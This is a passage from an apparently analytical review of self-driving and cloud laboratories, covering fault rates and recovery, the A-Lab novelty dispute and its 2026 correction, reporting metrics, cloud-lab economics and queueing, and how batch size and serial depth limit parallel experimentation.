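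In their review, Xu and colleagues divide failures in a similar way and warn against judging a laboratory by a single score. A low score might mean that the robot carried out a good experiment badly or that the algorithm chose a poor one, and these problems need different fixes. They propose counting actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately.

### Handling failures and faulty instructions

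Automated protocols often have many steps, and small failure rates add up. If each step works with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* steps work is *p*ⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% each,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so about two attempts in five fail. At 99.9% per step, the chance of success rises to 95%. But even that would be far too low for AutoDNA's data-storage task, which took 9,365 steps. Without any way to recover from faults, it would succeed about once in 12,000 attempts.

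Long protocols therefore depend on noticing faults and correcting them. Suppose a laboratory catches nine out of ten failed steps and can repeat each of those once. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the 50-step protocol succeeds 95% of the time. Catching and correcting faults helps almost as much as making every step ten times more reliable. However, some faults, such as adding too much acid, cannot be corrected.

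*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, by Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, reports that most laboratory robots don't check their work in this way. In most self-driving laboratories, they handle objects without detecting or correcting errors in real time. The LIRA module uses an AI model that interprets both images and text to locate equipment precisely and inspect whether a step has worked, so that the robot can adapt if something is out of place. LIRA cut the time needed to locate equipment to a tenth of what it had been, but the calculation above depends on what share of faults the module catches.

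Faults can also arise before the robot moves. R&D World reports on AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which language-model agents turn a typed request into instructions for a commercial laboratory robot. The developers tested 20 versions, ten times each, on five experiments that ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed reaction across several plates. The final version always loaded its instructions onto the robot for the first four experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. But the robot could fully execute only two of the five, so successful loading is weak evidence that an experiment will work.

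AutoLabs checks its own instructions before sending them, repeatedly if necessary. Checks against a list of criteria improved the procedure. Open-ended checks were better at catching wrong amounts of chemicals, but they sometimes introduced needless steps, such as extra additions of water.

Human help had mixed effects. An expert engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved the results significantly but missed some errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, its instructions were less accurate than those it produced alone. These results come from one instrument in one laboratory.

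To repair a failure, people need to know where it began. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a log that distinguishes between bad decisions by the AI model, actions that the safety software blocked, and device breakdowns. They have built an initial version of the control software but have not yet tested the full system on laboratory hardware.

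### How the A-Lab works

The best-known dispute over the reliability of an autonomous laboratory concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. The dispute is mainly about interpretation. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

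The team drew its targets from Materials Project entries that were marked "theoretical" and lay on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. It left out those with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. To screen out known compounds, software removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from over 24,000 papers. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 were expected to be stable in air, and the team chose 58 whose ingredients it could easily get.

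For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. It based these on the recipes for similar known materials, much as a chemist would. Another model suggested a temperature.

Robots weighed and mixed the powders, then loaded them into one of four furnaces, each with room for eight samples. The furnace held the chosen temperature for four hours. After the samples cooled, other machines ground them and measured each by X-ray diffraction for eight minutes. People loaded the ingredients and containers beforehand, cleaned the sample holders, and took over the analysis when the software could not fit the data well.

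X-ray diffraction identifies crystals by the angles at which they reflect X-rays strongly. These follow Bragg's law,

λ = 2*d* sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers of atoms, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Each compound has its own pattern of peaks, and a mixture shows the peaks of all its components.

The A-Lab had no measured diffraction patterns for its targets, so the software calculated them from the DFT structures. The PBE functional overestimates crystal volumes by about 4%, which shifts a peak at 2θ = 30° by about 0.4°. A learned correction reduced the volume error to just under 2% and the shift to about 0.2°.

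A neural network compared each measured pattern with the calculated ones. The software ran 100 variants of the network and took the most common answer. Another program then did a Rietveld refinement, which computes the full pattern expected from a proposed mixture and adjusts the crystals' dimensions and amounts until the computed pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The team had trained this program on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

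The A-Lab stopped if the target made up more than half of the sample. Otherwise, an algorithm worked out which reactions had taken place and looked for a better route. For example, the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two intermediate compounds that would release only 8 meV per atom by turning into the target. Different ingredients led to an intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield reached 75%. The search depends on identifying products correctly, because a mistake would put a false reaction into the algorithm's records.

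The hardware was fairly reliable. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement an average fault rate of about 3.9% over 2,455 samples and a year and a half, and the rate generally fell over time. The faults included communication errors and robotic arms that failed to pick up or put down objects. About 96 samples would have met a fault if the rate is per sample, or about 18% of samples if it applies to each of the five tasks listed in the supplement.

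A short campaign can overstate a laboratory's usual pace. The A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day during its 17-day campaign, but averaged only 4.5 samples a day over the year and a half. Some of the difference may be due to days when nobody had experiments to run.

### Whether the compounds were new

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They praised the robots and the choice of recipes, but objected to how the A-Lab team had identified the products.

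They examined 43 compounds, which were the original 41 and two more that the team had obtained by reworking failed samples by hand. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error, sometimes several in the same compound:

- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measurement so poorly that it proved nothing.
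- In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted, usually a disordered version.
- In 24, there was no evidence that the elements occupied separate sites as predicted, and chemists already knew a disordered version of the compound.
- In three, the A-Lab had identified the compound correctly, but it was already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database.

Only one of the 36, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of these errors, but Leeman and colleagues concluded that no compound on the list was new when the paper came out.

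Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ is a clear example of an interpretation failure. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, and a peak at 18.4° should be 59% as high as the strongest peak. It should be 33% as high in the known crystal, where the two metals share sites. The peak was far higher in the A-Lab's model than in the measurement, which is evidence against the predicted arrangement.

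For some other compounds, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the crystals were ordered or disordered. Five of the targets were lead antimony oxides in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. In one of them the other metal is tin, which scatters X-rays almost exactly like antimony, so the ordered and disordered crystals have nearly identical patterns. The software still reported a success. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s, and the family includes variants of Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. Leeman and colleagues argue that if a known compound explains the data, chemists have no reason to infer a new one.

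They had to read the data off published graphs, which limits their analysis, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. But their case for disorder also rests on the earlier literature, which doesn't depend on the quality of the graphs.

Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, whose group runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data supporting the original identifications. He acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

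### The correction

In a later *Author Correction* in *Nature* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Peer reviewers assessed the new analysis.

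| | 2023 claim | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Meaning of "new" | No earlier report found for 52 of the 58 | Absent from the training data of the software that proposes recipes |

The corrected paper's title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer includes the word "novel". The paper also states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 in which Leeman and colleagues looked for errors.

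The team therefore no longer claims to have discovered 41 materials, but it maintains that the A-Lab made 36 of its targets. It argues that in each case, no model fits the measured pattern satisfactorily unless it includes the target. Leeman and colleagues had found that known compounds, or mixtures of them, explained many of the patterns better. The two sides disagree partly about definitions, since the team counts some products as disordered versions of its targets while the critics consider them known compounds. They also disagree about the quality of some of the fits. One critic told Chemistry World that, for now, a knowledgeable person still has to determine what the laboratory made.

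By the team's own count, the software was right in 36 of the 40 cases where it reported success, so *i* would be 90% for these claims. The critics' figure would be far lower. The 17 days measure how fast the A-Lab can make and test powders, but not how fast it can discover materials, because a discovery also requires someone to search the older literature and, where X-rays can't detect how the atoms are ordered, to use another technique.

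A recipe that clearly produces something other than the target still gives a usable negative result, so *y* could be well above 30% despite the recipes' low success rate. The A-Lab also used such results to skip recipes that led to intermediates it had already tested, which reduced the number of possible experiments by up to 80% for some targets.

Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, so the A-Lab's ability to learn from failures contributed less to the final count. Eleven of the 17 missing targets failed because the reactions were slow. Chemists have standard remedies for slow reactions, such as grinding the powder again and reheating it, but the A-Lab's algorithm could not order these steps. When people tried them by hand on the 11 targets, two more formed.

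### What laboratories report

Critics could challenge the A-Lab's results because the team had published its diffraction patterns. Many papers on self-driving laboratories give readers less to check. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) proposes that every such paper report seven things: degree of autonomy, operational lifetime, throughput, precision, material used per experiment, the range of conditions the laboratory can reach, and how efficiently its algorithm searches that range.

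Autonomous laboratories differ in how much work people still do. In a "piecewise" system, people carry results to the algorithm and its instructions back to the machines. In a "semi-closed-loop" system, the algorithm and the machines communicate directly, but people still do some steps, such as taking a measurement or resetting the equipment. A "closed-loop" system needs no human help. Volk and Abolhasani reserve the highest level for a laboratory that sets its own scientific goals, and no laboratory had reached that level. Less autonomy can be an advantage when experiments are expensive or equipment often fails, because a scientist can filter out faulty conditions and fix problems as they arise.

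Volk and Abolhasani want papers to report a laboratory's operational lifetime, or how long it can run, both with and without human help. Their own reactor could run for a month without cleaning, but someone had to make a fresh batch of an ingredient that spoiled within two days, so its lifetime was two days unassisted and up to a month assisted. They also want papers to separate what a laboratory has done from what it could do in theory. The same reactor could take over 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but only about 100 when the reactions were slow.

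The distinction matters for comparing published runs. The Liverpool mobile robot worked by itself for eight days. *AgentChemist* (2026) reports up to eight hours without human intervention for a robot that performs titrations and weighs solids. The A-Lab's 17-day run was "continuous", but it counts as assisted if people refilled powders or cleaned sample holders during it.

Precision is the spread of results when a laboratory repeats the same experiment. Volk and Abolhasani recommend running other, randomly chosen experiments between the repeats, because back-to-back repeats can bias the estimate. For example, residue from one run might affect the next, an effect that would not show up if both runs used the same chemicals. They argue that running more experiments often cannot compensate for noisy measurements.

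Volk and Abolhasani reviewed 17 studies of self-driving laboratories and found that 71% reported no data on precision, 65% did not compare their algorithm with any other method, and none quantified the range of conditions. The sample is small, and most of the studies predate 2023. But in January 2026, *Return on Experiment* still described evaluation as focused on outcomes such as the best yield and the number of experiments needed to reach a target.

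### Whether robots reproduce results better than people

Robots are likely to be more consistent than people because they don't get tired or improvise, and software can record every command they carry out. The A-Lab's robotic arms return to the same position to within 0.03 millimetres.

However, that figure describes the arms' movements, not how much the results vary. A fair test would compare the spread of results when a robot and a technician each repeat the same protocol many times. Precise movements do not guarantee consistent results. In the Ginkgo campaign, where machines dispensed the liquids, copies of the same mixture still typically varied by 17% after the staff had improved the process.

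Greater consistency would save experiments. The uncertainty of an average over *n* independent copies is

σ / √*n*

where σ is the standard deviation of a single copy. If σ is 17%, four copies give an uncertainty of 8.5%, and reducing it to 5% takes 12 copies. A robot with half the variation of a technician would need only a quarter as many copies for the same certainty. This could matter as much as working through the night.

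Averaging repeated measurements doesn't remove an error that affects all of them. A badly calibrated pipette or a program that misreads diffraction patterns can produce the same wrong result every time, and a laboratory that only repeats its own experiments may never detect the error. A second laboratory with different equipment is more likely to find it. But *ChemWorld* (2026) notes that the supply of samples, access to instruments and the time each experiment takes limit exact repetition on a large scale. It offers simulated chemistry experiments that researchers can replay under identical conditions. These can show whether an AI system makes consistent decisions, but not whether a real robot would get the same result in another laboratory.

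## Cloud laboratories

A research group that can't afford its own robots can rent time on those in a cloud laboratory. Armer (2023) compares cloud laboratories to cloud computing, which gives researchers shared software and as much computing power as they need, on demand. The comparison is imperfect because most computers can run most programs, while a chemical measurement needs a particular instrument, and physical samples such as cells have to be shipped.

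### How an order travels

The user first writes the protocol in a form that software can read. Customers of Emerald Cloud Lab use Symbolic Lab Language, which Wolfram's *Emerald Cloud Lab* (2026) describes as a specialised extension of the Wolfram programming language. Strateos (2021), another provider, let customers order through a web interface or directly from their own software. Ginkgo Bioworks accepts protocols in plain language. Its AI agent, EstiMate, checks whether the machines can run the protocol and quotes a price.

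The user then ships any samples the facility doesn't stock. Scheduling software divides the work into tasks and assigns them to machines. At Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, a large screen shows each robot's tasks for the day, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). The results go back to the user as data files, or straight into the algorithm that chooses the next experiment.

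Cloud laboratories move some of the manual work from the customer's building to the provider's without eliminating it. Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science — they’re here*, reports that Emerald's staff loaded reagents and samples by hand, following instructions on a screen. Emerald Cloud Lab's *No Shortcuts to the Lab of the Future* lists this loading among the unsolved problems in robotics, along with handling delicate labware and carrying large bottles. Staff also repair the instruments.

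### The main facilities

| Facility | Equipment | Price | Users and waiting time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Cloud Lab, Austin | About 230 machines (2024) | $30,295 a month for a start-up, on a price page that seems to date from 2020 | Seven of the ten largest drug companies; experiments start after 12 hours on average, by its own account | Open |
| Strateos, Menlo Park and San Diego | Over 200 instruments (2021) | About $25 per protein design in one university project | Drug companies and universities | Turned to building private laboratories in 2023 |
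| Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh | About 200 types of machine planned | $40 million to build | Meant for staff and students | Due in 2022 but still unfinished in late 2023; later described as in place |
| Ginkgo Cloud Lab, Boston | Over 70 instruments (2026) | A quote for each protocol | A handful of inquiries a day in mid-2026 | Open |

Emerald has grown the most. It moved from the San Francisco Bay Area to a building seven times larger, with more than $30 million of equipment and room for 500 experiments at once, according to Fast Company's *This cloud-based lab uses AI and robotics* (2024).

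Emerald Cloud Lab charges by the number of experiments a customer can run at the same time. The company calls these "threads", according to Ireland's *What are Cloud Labs?* (2022). Its price page listed two threads and three software licences for a start-up at $30,295 a month after discounts, not including usage charges or $12,500 for training. An article in R&D World says that a year's subscription often costs less than a single piece of laboratory equipment, but at about $364,000 a year, this would be true only of expensive instruments.

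Emerald Cloud Lab also claims that its customers process 7,064 samples per scientist per year, compared with 2,220 in a traditional laboratory, and that a paper costs them $107,600 instead of $146,300. Emerald offers the underlying data only on request. Even if the figures are right, customers processed three times as many samples but only halved the time to publish a paper, from 1.96 years to one. One would expect this if much of the time goes into work that the robots don't do.

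Strateos was formed in 2019 by the merger of Transcriptic and 3Scan, and opened a remote-controlled laboratory with the drug company Eli Lilly in 2020. Strateos' *News and Media* lists a $56 million funding round in 2021. In 2023, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on designing private cloud laboratories at its customers' own sites. It attributed the change to demand from drug companies and said that it had finished multimillion-dollar design projects for two of the twenty largest. Companies usually present a retreat this way, so the announcement is weak evidence about how well the public service had sold. Strateos didn't say whether outside users could keep using its existing laboratories.

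Carnegie Mellon commissioned a copy of Emerald's laboratory. Castellanos (2021) reported in August that the university expected to finish it by the summer of 2022, but in November 2023 Carnegie Mellon still described it as "soon to open". Strada's undated page *Revolutionizing Research Through Automation at the CMU Cloud Lab* says that the university now has the laboratory. The delay of more than a year matters for forecasts that assume society can add experimental capacity as quickly as it adds computers.

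Ginkgo opened its service to outside users in March 2026. *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026) recounts that the company had earlier engineered yeast to make fragrances, reached a valuation of $17.5 billion in 2021, and earned much of its revenue from pandemic testing until that market shrank. It is now moving all its research services onto the robots and removing its traditional benches. The GPT-5 campaign ran on the same infrastructure. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the service receives a handful of inquiries a day. Not every inquiry becomes an order. In October 2026, Ginkgo promised free time on the machines to research teams in a US National Science Foundation programme.

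Ginkgo, like Strateos, also sells whole laboratories. It installed a $47 million system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and the drug company Novo is buying one for its site in Waltham, Massachusetts. Novo had previously used Ginkgo as an outside research partner (Chowdhry, *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site*).

Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, write that commercial cloud laboratories have matured into a credible way to run experiments remotely. The record supports this claim about the technology, but it is less clear that enough scientists want to buy experiments this way.

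### SAMPLE

*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of a self-driving campaign in a cloud laboratory. Its system, SAMPLE, searched for versions of a sugar-cutting enzyme that could survive higher temperatures. The campaign ran at Strateos. The team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had set up the procedure on its own robot, but the robot was a decade old and kept breaking down, according to the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *‘Self-driving lab’ speeds protein discovery process*.

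The team ordered 34 pieces of DNA that fit together in 1,352 combinations, each encoding a different enzyme. Four copies of the software, called agents, started with the same six natural enzymes and worked separately. Each agent used a Gaussian process to predict how much heat an enzyme would tolerate and whether it would work at all. Each agent then picked three designs per round for 20 rounds.

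For each design, the robots joined the DNA pieces, copied the resulting gene, and made the protein in a cell-free mixture. They then heated samples to a range of temperatures and measured how much activity remained. The software checked that the DNA had formed, that the measurements followed the expected curve, and that the activity was above background. A design that failed any check went back into the list of possible experiments.

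About 9% of the experiments failed, probably because of liquid-handling errors. Many more were inconclusive, mostly because an agent had to test an inactive enzyme twice before it could classify it as inactive. The checks also missed two faulty results in which inactive enzymes wrongly appeared heat-tolerant. The team deliberately left these in the data, and both agents recovered from the errors.

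All four agents found enzymes that tolerated at least 12 °C more than the natural ones, while searching less than 2% of the combinations. When people remade the best four by standard methods, all were clearly more stable than the best natural enzyme, two of them by nearly 10 °C. Chance had a large effect on the agents' speed. Noise in the first measurements led the agents to choose different second steps, and one found stable enzymes by round 7 while another took until round 17.

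SAMPLE's 20 rounds took just under six months. Each round needed ten hours of laboratory work at Strateos, split over two days, for a total of about 200 hours, or 5% of the elapsed time. A shipping delay stopped the work for two and a half months. Breakdowns, other downtime and restocking took up much of the rest. Rapp and colleagues estimate that people would have needed 6 to 12 months, and that SAMPLE could finish in two months with better planning.

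In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI copilots and cloud labs turbocharge research*, Strateos says it cut the project's experimental cycle from eight days to six hours. The paper gives ten hours for a round, but the average round took almost nine days including stoppages.

A run of 20 rounds with one agent cost an estimated $5,200. Strateos's fee was $1,500 of that, or $25 for each of the 60 designs, and the rest paid for DNA and reagents. This is cheap, but the estimate leaves out the work of developing the procedure. The team also acknowledges that the problem was fairly easy, because some laboratories could have tested all 1,352 enzymes.

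### Whether sharing lowers the cost

A cloud laboratory pays for its building, instruments and most of its staff whether or not anyone uses them. Let *F* be this fixed cost per year, *C* the number of runs the laboratory could do in a year, *u* its utilisation (the share of that capacity in use), and *v* the cost of materials and handling for one run. Then

cost per run = *F* / (*u* × *C*) + *v*

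Take a hypothetical facility with fixed costs of $10 million a year, a capacity of 100,000 runs, and materials at $50 a run:

| Utilisation | Runs per year | Fixed cost per run | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| 50% | 50,000 | $200 | $250 |
| 90% | 90,000 | $111 | $161 |

Suppose a research group could instead buy its own small system, with fixed costs of $500,000 a year and a capacity of 5,000 runs a year. If the group needs only 500 runs, each costs $1,050 in-house, and the cloud laboratory at half capacity costs about a quarter as much. At 5,000 runs, the in-house cost falls to $150 per run, which is cheaper than the cloud laboratory. The two options break even at 2,500 runs a year if the provider adds no profit.

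This could explain why drug companies buy their own systems after trying a shared one. Sharing saves the most money for small and occasional users, but a provider needs many of them to fill its machines. When a large customer leaves, utilisation falls and the cost per run rises for the remaining customers.

A subscription passes some of this risk to the customer. A start-up on Emerald's old price list would pay about $505 per experiment if it ran 60 in a month, but about $5,050 if it ran six.

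Full machines also mean longer queues. In the simplest model of a queue, with one machine, randomly timed orders and runs of random length, the average wait is

wait = average run time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

If a run takes four hours on average, the wait is four hours at 50% utilisation and 36 hours at 90%. Several identical machines shorten the queue, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation* says the company adds instruments as demand grows. The company's advertised average wait of 12 hours is short for a single experiment. But 12-hour waits before each of SAMPLE's 20 rounds would have added up to 240 hours, more than the laboratory work itself. Users with many sequential rounds would therefore do better to reserve machines, which again leaves some machines idle.

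### What limits use

Someone has to translate a protocol before a robot can run it, and this costs the same however many times the robot runs it. If adapting a protocol costs $20,000, it adds $5 to each of 4,000 runs but $500 to each of 40. Many academic projects are closer to the second case, since researchers often change the method after seeing a few results. Users also have to learn the system, which takes about ten experiments at Emerald, according to Ireland. Ginkgo's plain-language ordering should reduce this effort, although scientists must still supply details that a colleague in their own lab would already know.

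Shipping adds days to any campaign that requires the user to send a new sample each round. SAMPLE largely avoided this because its 34 pieces of DNA could produce every design, so the agents only had to send instructions. Even so, a delayed delivery caused its longest stoppage. A group that works with fresh tissue from patients might not be able to use a distant laboratory.

A facility may also lack the right instrument. SAMPLE's robots had a plate reader, which measures colour and fluorescence, so the system could improve only properties that a test can convert into colour or fluorescence. Rapp and colleagues call the need for such a test the greatest barrier to using SAMPLE for other protein functions. Providers do add instruments over time. In October 2026, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that Ginkgo's Boston laboratory was adding Araceli's instrument for imaging cells.

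Adding an instrument is slow partly because most manufacturers use their own software interfaces, so a specialist has to write code to connect each device to the others. In August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to selected laboratories and manufacturers. The standard gives every device a driver, software that, like AutoDNA's, reduces the device to a few simple commands, such as "read" and "write". The user can add, in ordinary language, facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver turns these into a reference file for an AI agent, which lists what the device can do and which safety limits apply.

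The agent can then operate several devices together, or write a script that runs without it. A script is more useful for routine work because it does the same thing every time and doesn't wait for the agent to reason. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* reports that the agent's role in all four published pilots was to write such a script.

Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used it to link a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, which ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces. Their experiments on how cells or molecules respond to different doses ran about three times faster than before. These are early results that the developer chose to publish. Faster set-up would help most in laboratories that often change their equipment.

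The standard works only with devices that have a programming interface, and Anthropic had not yet made it open source. It also covers commands to devices rather than whole experiments, so a customer moving from Emerald to Ginkgo would still have to rewrite the protocol. An agent using a common interface can also still misunderstand how materials behave. At the biotechnology company Genentech, samples foamed during a protein test, and researchers had to explain to Claude that the resulting errors had a physical cause and that changing the code would not fix them.

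## Running experiments in parallel, and what still takes time

A laboratory with enough equipment, rented or owned, can run experiments in parallel. Ian Foster co-leads the autonomous discovery programme at Argonne, a US national laboratory. In the laboratory's *Inside Argonne’s push toward autonomous scientific discovery*, he says that a person can carry out one experiment at a time but "can't perform 1,000 experiments simultaneously". Geoffrey von Maltzahn, who runs the company Lila Sciences, told Brodsky in *The scientific sprint* that its autonomous laboratories can run thousands at once. In *LILA’s ADVANCED AI*, the company asks readers to imagine every field with "a thousand research teams, running experiments in parallel".

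There is little public evidence of how much time this saves. Von Maltzahn cites a search for catalysts that make hydrogen without platinum-group metals, which took four months when experts had estimated a decade with conventional methods. This compares a company's own result with an estimate. The Argonne article puts the potential speedup at tens to hundreds of times, but says the system is not yet faster than a human scientist.

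It also matters which experiments run together. In *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (von Maltzahn, 2025), the thousands of parallel experiments are spread across several fields. A laboratory that works on batteries and antibodies at the same time gets more done, but neither project finishes sooner.

### How to test thousands of things at once

The simplest way to run experiments in parallel is to use a multi-well plate, which can have up to 1,536 wells. Each well is a separate experiment, so a robot can in principle give each one different ingredients. Other conditions are harder to vary. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform at the drug company Roche that runs 96 reactions together but has only four heating wells. A batch can therefore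 include at most four temperatures, and the team usually limited itself to two.

Pooled methods don't need separate wells. In a pooled genetic screen, biologists grow millions of cells together and use CRISPR to switch off a different gene in each small group. Each cell carries a piece of RNA, called a guide, that determines which gene CRISPR switches off. With four guides for each of 20,000 genes and 500 cells per guide, the screen needs 40 million cells, which fit in a few flasks. The biologists add a drug, let the cells grow for two or three weeks, and count the guides by sequencing. If a guide has become rare, the cells probably needed the gene it targets to survive the drug.

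Chemists do something similar with DNA-encoded libraries. They divide a mixture into, say, 1,000 portions, attach a different chemical building block to the molecules in each, and add a short DNA tag that records which block they used. Then they mix the portions together and divide the mixture again. Three rounds take 3,000 reactions and can produce 1,000³, or a billion, different molecules. The chemists add the target protein, wash away whatever does not stick to it, and read the tags of the molecules that remain.

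For metals and ceramics, researchers can make a combinatorial film by depositing several elements onto one wafer from different sides. The composition changes gradually across the wafer, so each spot is a different material.

These methods greatly increase the batch size, but they restrict the questions researchers can ask. A DNA-encoded library shows which molecules bind to a target, but chemists must then remake the promising ones without their DNA tags to find out what they do. All the spots on a film go through the furnace together, so researchers can't heat each one differently. Measurement can also become the slow step. If an instrument needs eight minutes per spot, as the A-Lab's X-ray machine did per sample, 300 spots take 40 hours.

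None of these shortcuts apply when each sample must be synthesized separately. Argonne National Laboratory lists logistics among the biggest challenges of an autonomous laboratory, because testing 10,000 materials means making, tracking and processing 10,000 samples.

### Serial depth

Suppose a campaign needs 120 usable results and the usable fraction is 0.8. The laboratory must run

120 / 0.8 = 150 experiments.

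If each round takes ten hours, the campaign lasts 1,500 hours with one experiment at a time and 150 hours in batches of ten. Now suppose its serial depth is eight, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The campaign can then never take less than 80 hours. In the notation of the campaign formula, the largest useful batch is

*B* = *N* / (*y* × *D*) = 120 / (0.8 × 8) ≈ 19.

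| Experiments per round | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1,500 hours |
| 10 | 15 | 150 hours |
| 19 | 8 | 80 hours |
| 1,000 | 8 | 80 hours |

A laboratory that can run 1,000 experiments at once would finish this campaign no sooner than one that can run 19. The larger laboratory could run about 50 such campaigns in parallel, which is valuable if there are that many worth running.

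A laboratory with spare capacity can sometimes shorten a series of dependent experiments by running every possible branch at once and ignoring the ones it turns out not to need. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to a known next experiment, eight rounds can be replaced by a single round of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 experiments. With ten possible outcomes per experiment, that single round requires about 11 million. The method fails when a later experiment physically needs the product of an earlier one, or when nobody can say in advance what they would try after a surprising result.

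Serial depth is hard to measure in real campaigns because a team may run more rounds than it needs. GPT-5's campaign with Ginkgo ran six rounds over six months. OpenAI writes about this work that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories exist to remove that bottleneck. But six 20-hour reactions, run one after another, account for only five days of the six months. Running more reactions in parallel would have done little to shorten the rest.

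### Why large batches learn less per experiment

The worked example assumes that the campaign needs 120 usable results whatever the batch size. In practice the number tends to rise with batch size, because an algorithm that chooses 20 experiments together cannot use the result of the first to improve its choice of the second. The crudest method is to take the conditions with the highest individual scores, but *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that these may all cluster around the same predicted optimum. In a search for the best reaction temperature, the algorithm might pick 92, 93 and 94 °C, which would give almost the same information. One remedy is to choose the experiments one by one and lower the score of any condition close to those already in the batch. This spreads the experiments out, but the algorithm still chooses them all before seeing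 any of their results.

In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023), Ginsburg, Hippe, Foster and colleagues at Argonne compared batch sizes on a physical robot that mixed four dyes to match a shade of grey. The robot made 128 samples in each of seven runs, with a different batch size for each run, from 1 to 64. After each batch, a camera measured the colours and an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and alters the best mixtures so far, proposed the next ones. Runs with smaller batches generally came closer to the target but took longer. The run with one sample at a time lasted 8 hours and 12 minutes, including about three hours spent carrying the plate between instruments. The team did only one run per batch size, and the random first guesses affected the results, so the experiment shows a trend but not its exact size.

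In *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023) used repeated simulations to study laboratories where a new sample enters the first station as soon as the previous one leaves. The algorithm must therefore choose experiments while others are unfinished. On a model built from 177 real experiments with conductive coatings, the algorithm needed the fewest experiments to reach the best result when none were pending, and more as the number pending rose to seven. A selection rule that the builders of the real laboratory had designed for pending experiments did no better than the standard rules.

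Wen and colleagues recommend running expensive experiments one at a time and cheap ones in parallel. If only speed matters, it is usually better to keep several experiments moving through the lab's stations at once. With seven experiments still pending when the next one starts, and stations that take equally long, this finishes up to eight times as many experiments per day as running them one at a time. At that full rate, it is slower only if it needs more than eight times as many experiments to reach the same result.

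Other comparisons disagree about how large the penalty is:

- *Benchmarking Active Learning Protocols for Ligand-Binding Affinity Prediction* fixed the total at 360 compounds and varied the later batches from 20 to 120. Smaller batches found more of the strongest binders on every dataset.
- *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) allowed 60 trials to tune a simulation of chip etching. The final error was about 0.4 with batches of four to six, but 0.84 with batches of ten and 0.92 with batches of 12.
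- *Think Global and Act Local* (2021) found that batches of up to eight cut the time almost in proportion, with little loss in the final result.
- *Active Learning Approach for Guiding Site-of-Metabolism Measurement and Annotation* found that a model learned about as well from batches of up to 100 data points as from one at a time.

The penalty was greatest where large batches left few chances to learn. In the etching test, batches of 12 allowed only five updates. The metabolism model also had a different goal, to predict well everywhere rather than find a single best case, and feedback probably matters less for that. All four comparisons used stored or simulated results.

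*Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Azimi, Jalali and Fern, 2011) describes a way to avoid some of this loss. An algorithm that chooses experiments one at a time sometimes picks several in a row that hardly affect one another. The method detects these cases and runs the experiments together, so the batch size changes from round to round. In eight tests, it saved substantial time with little effect on the results.

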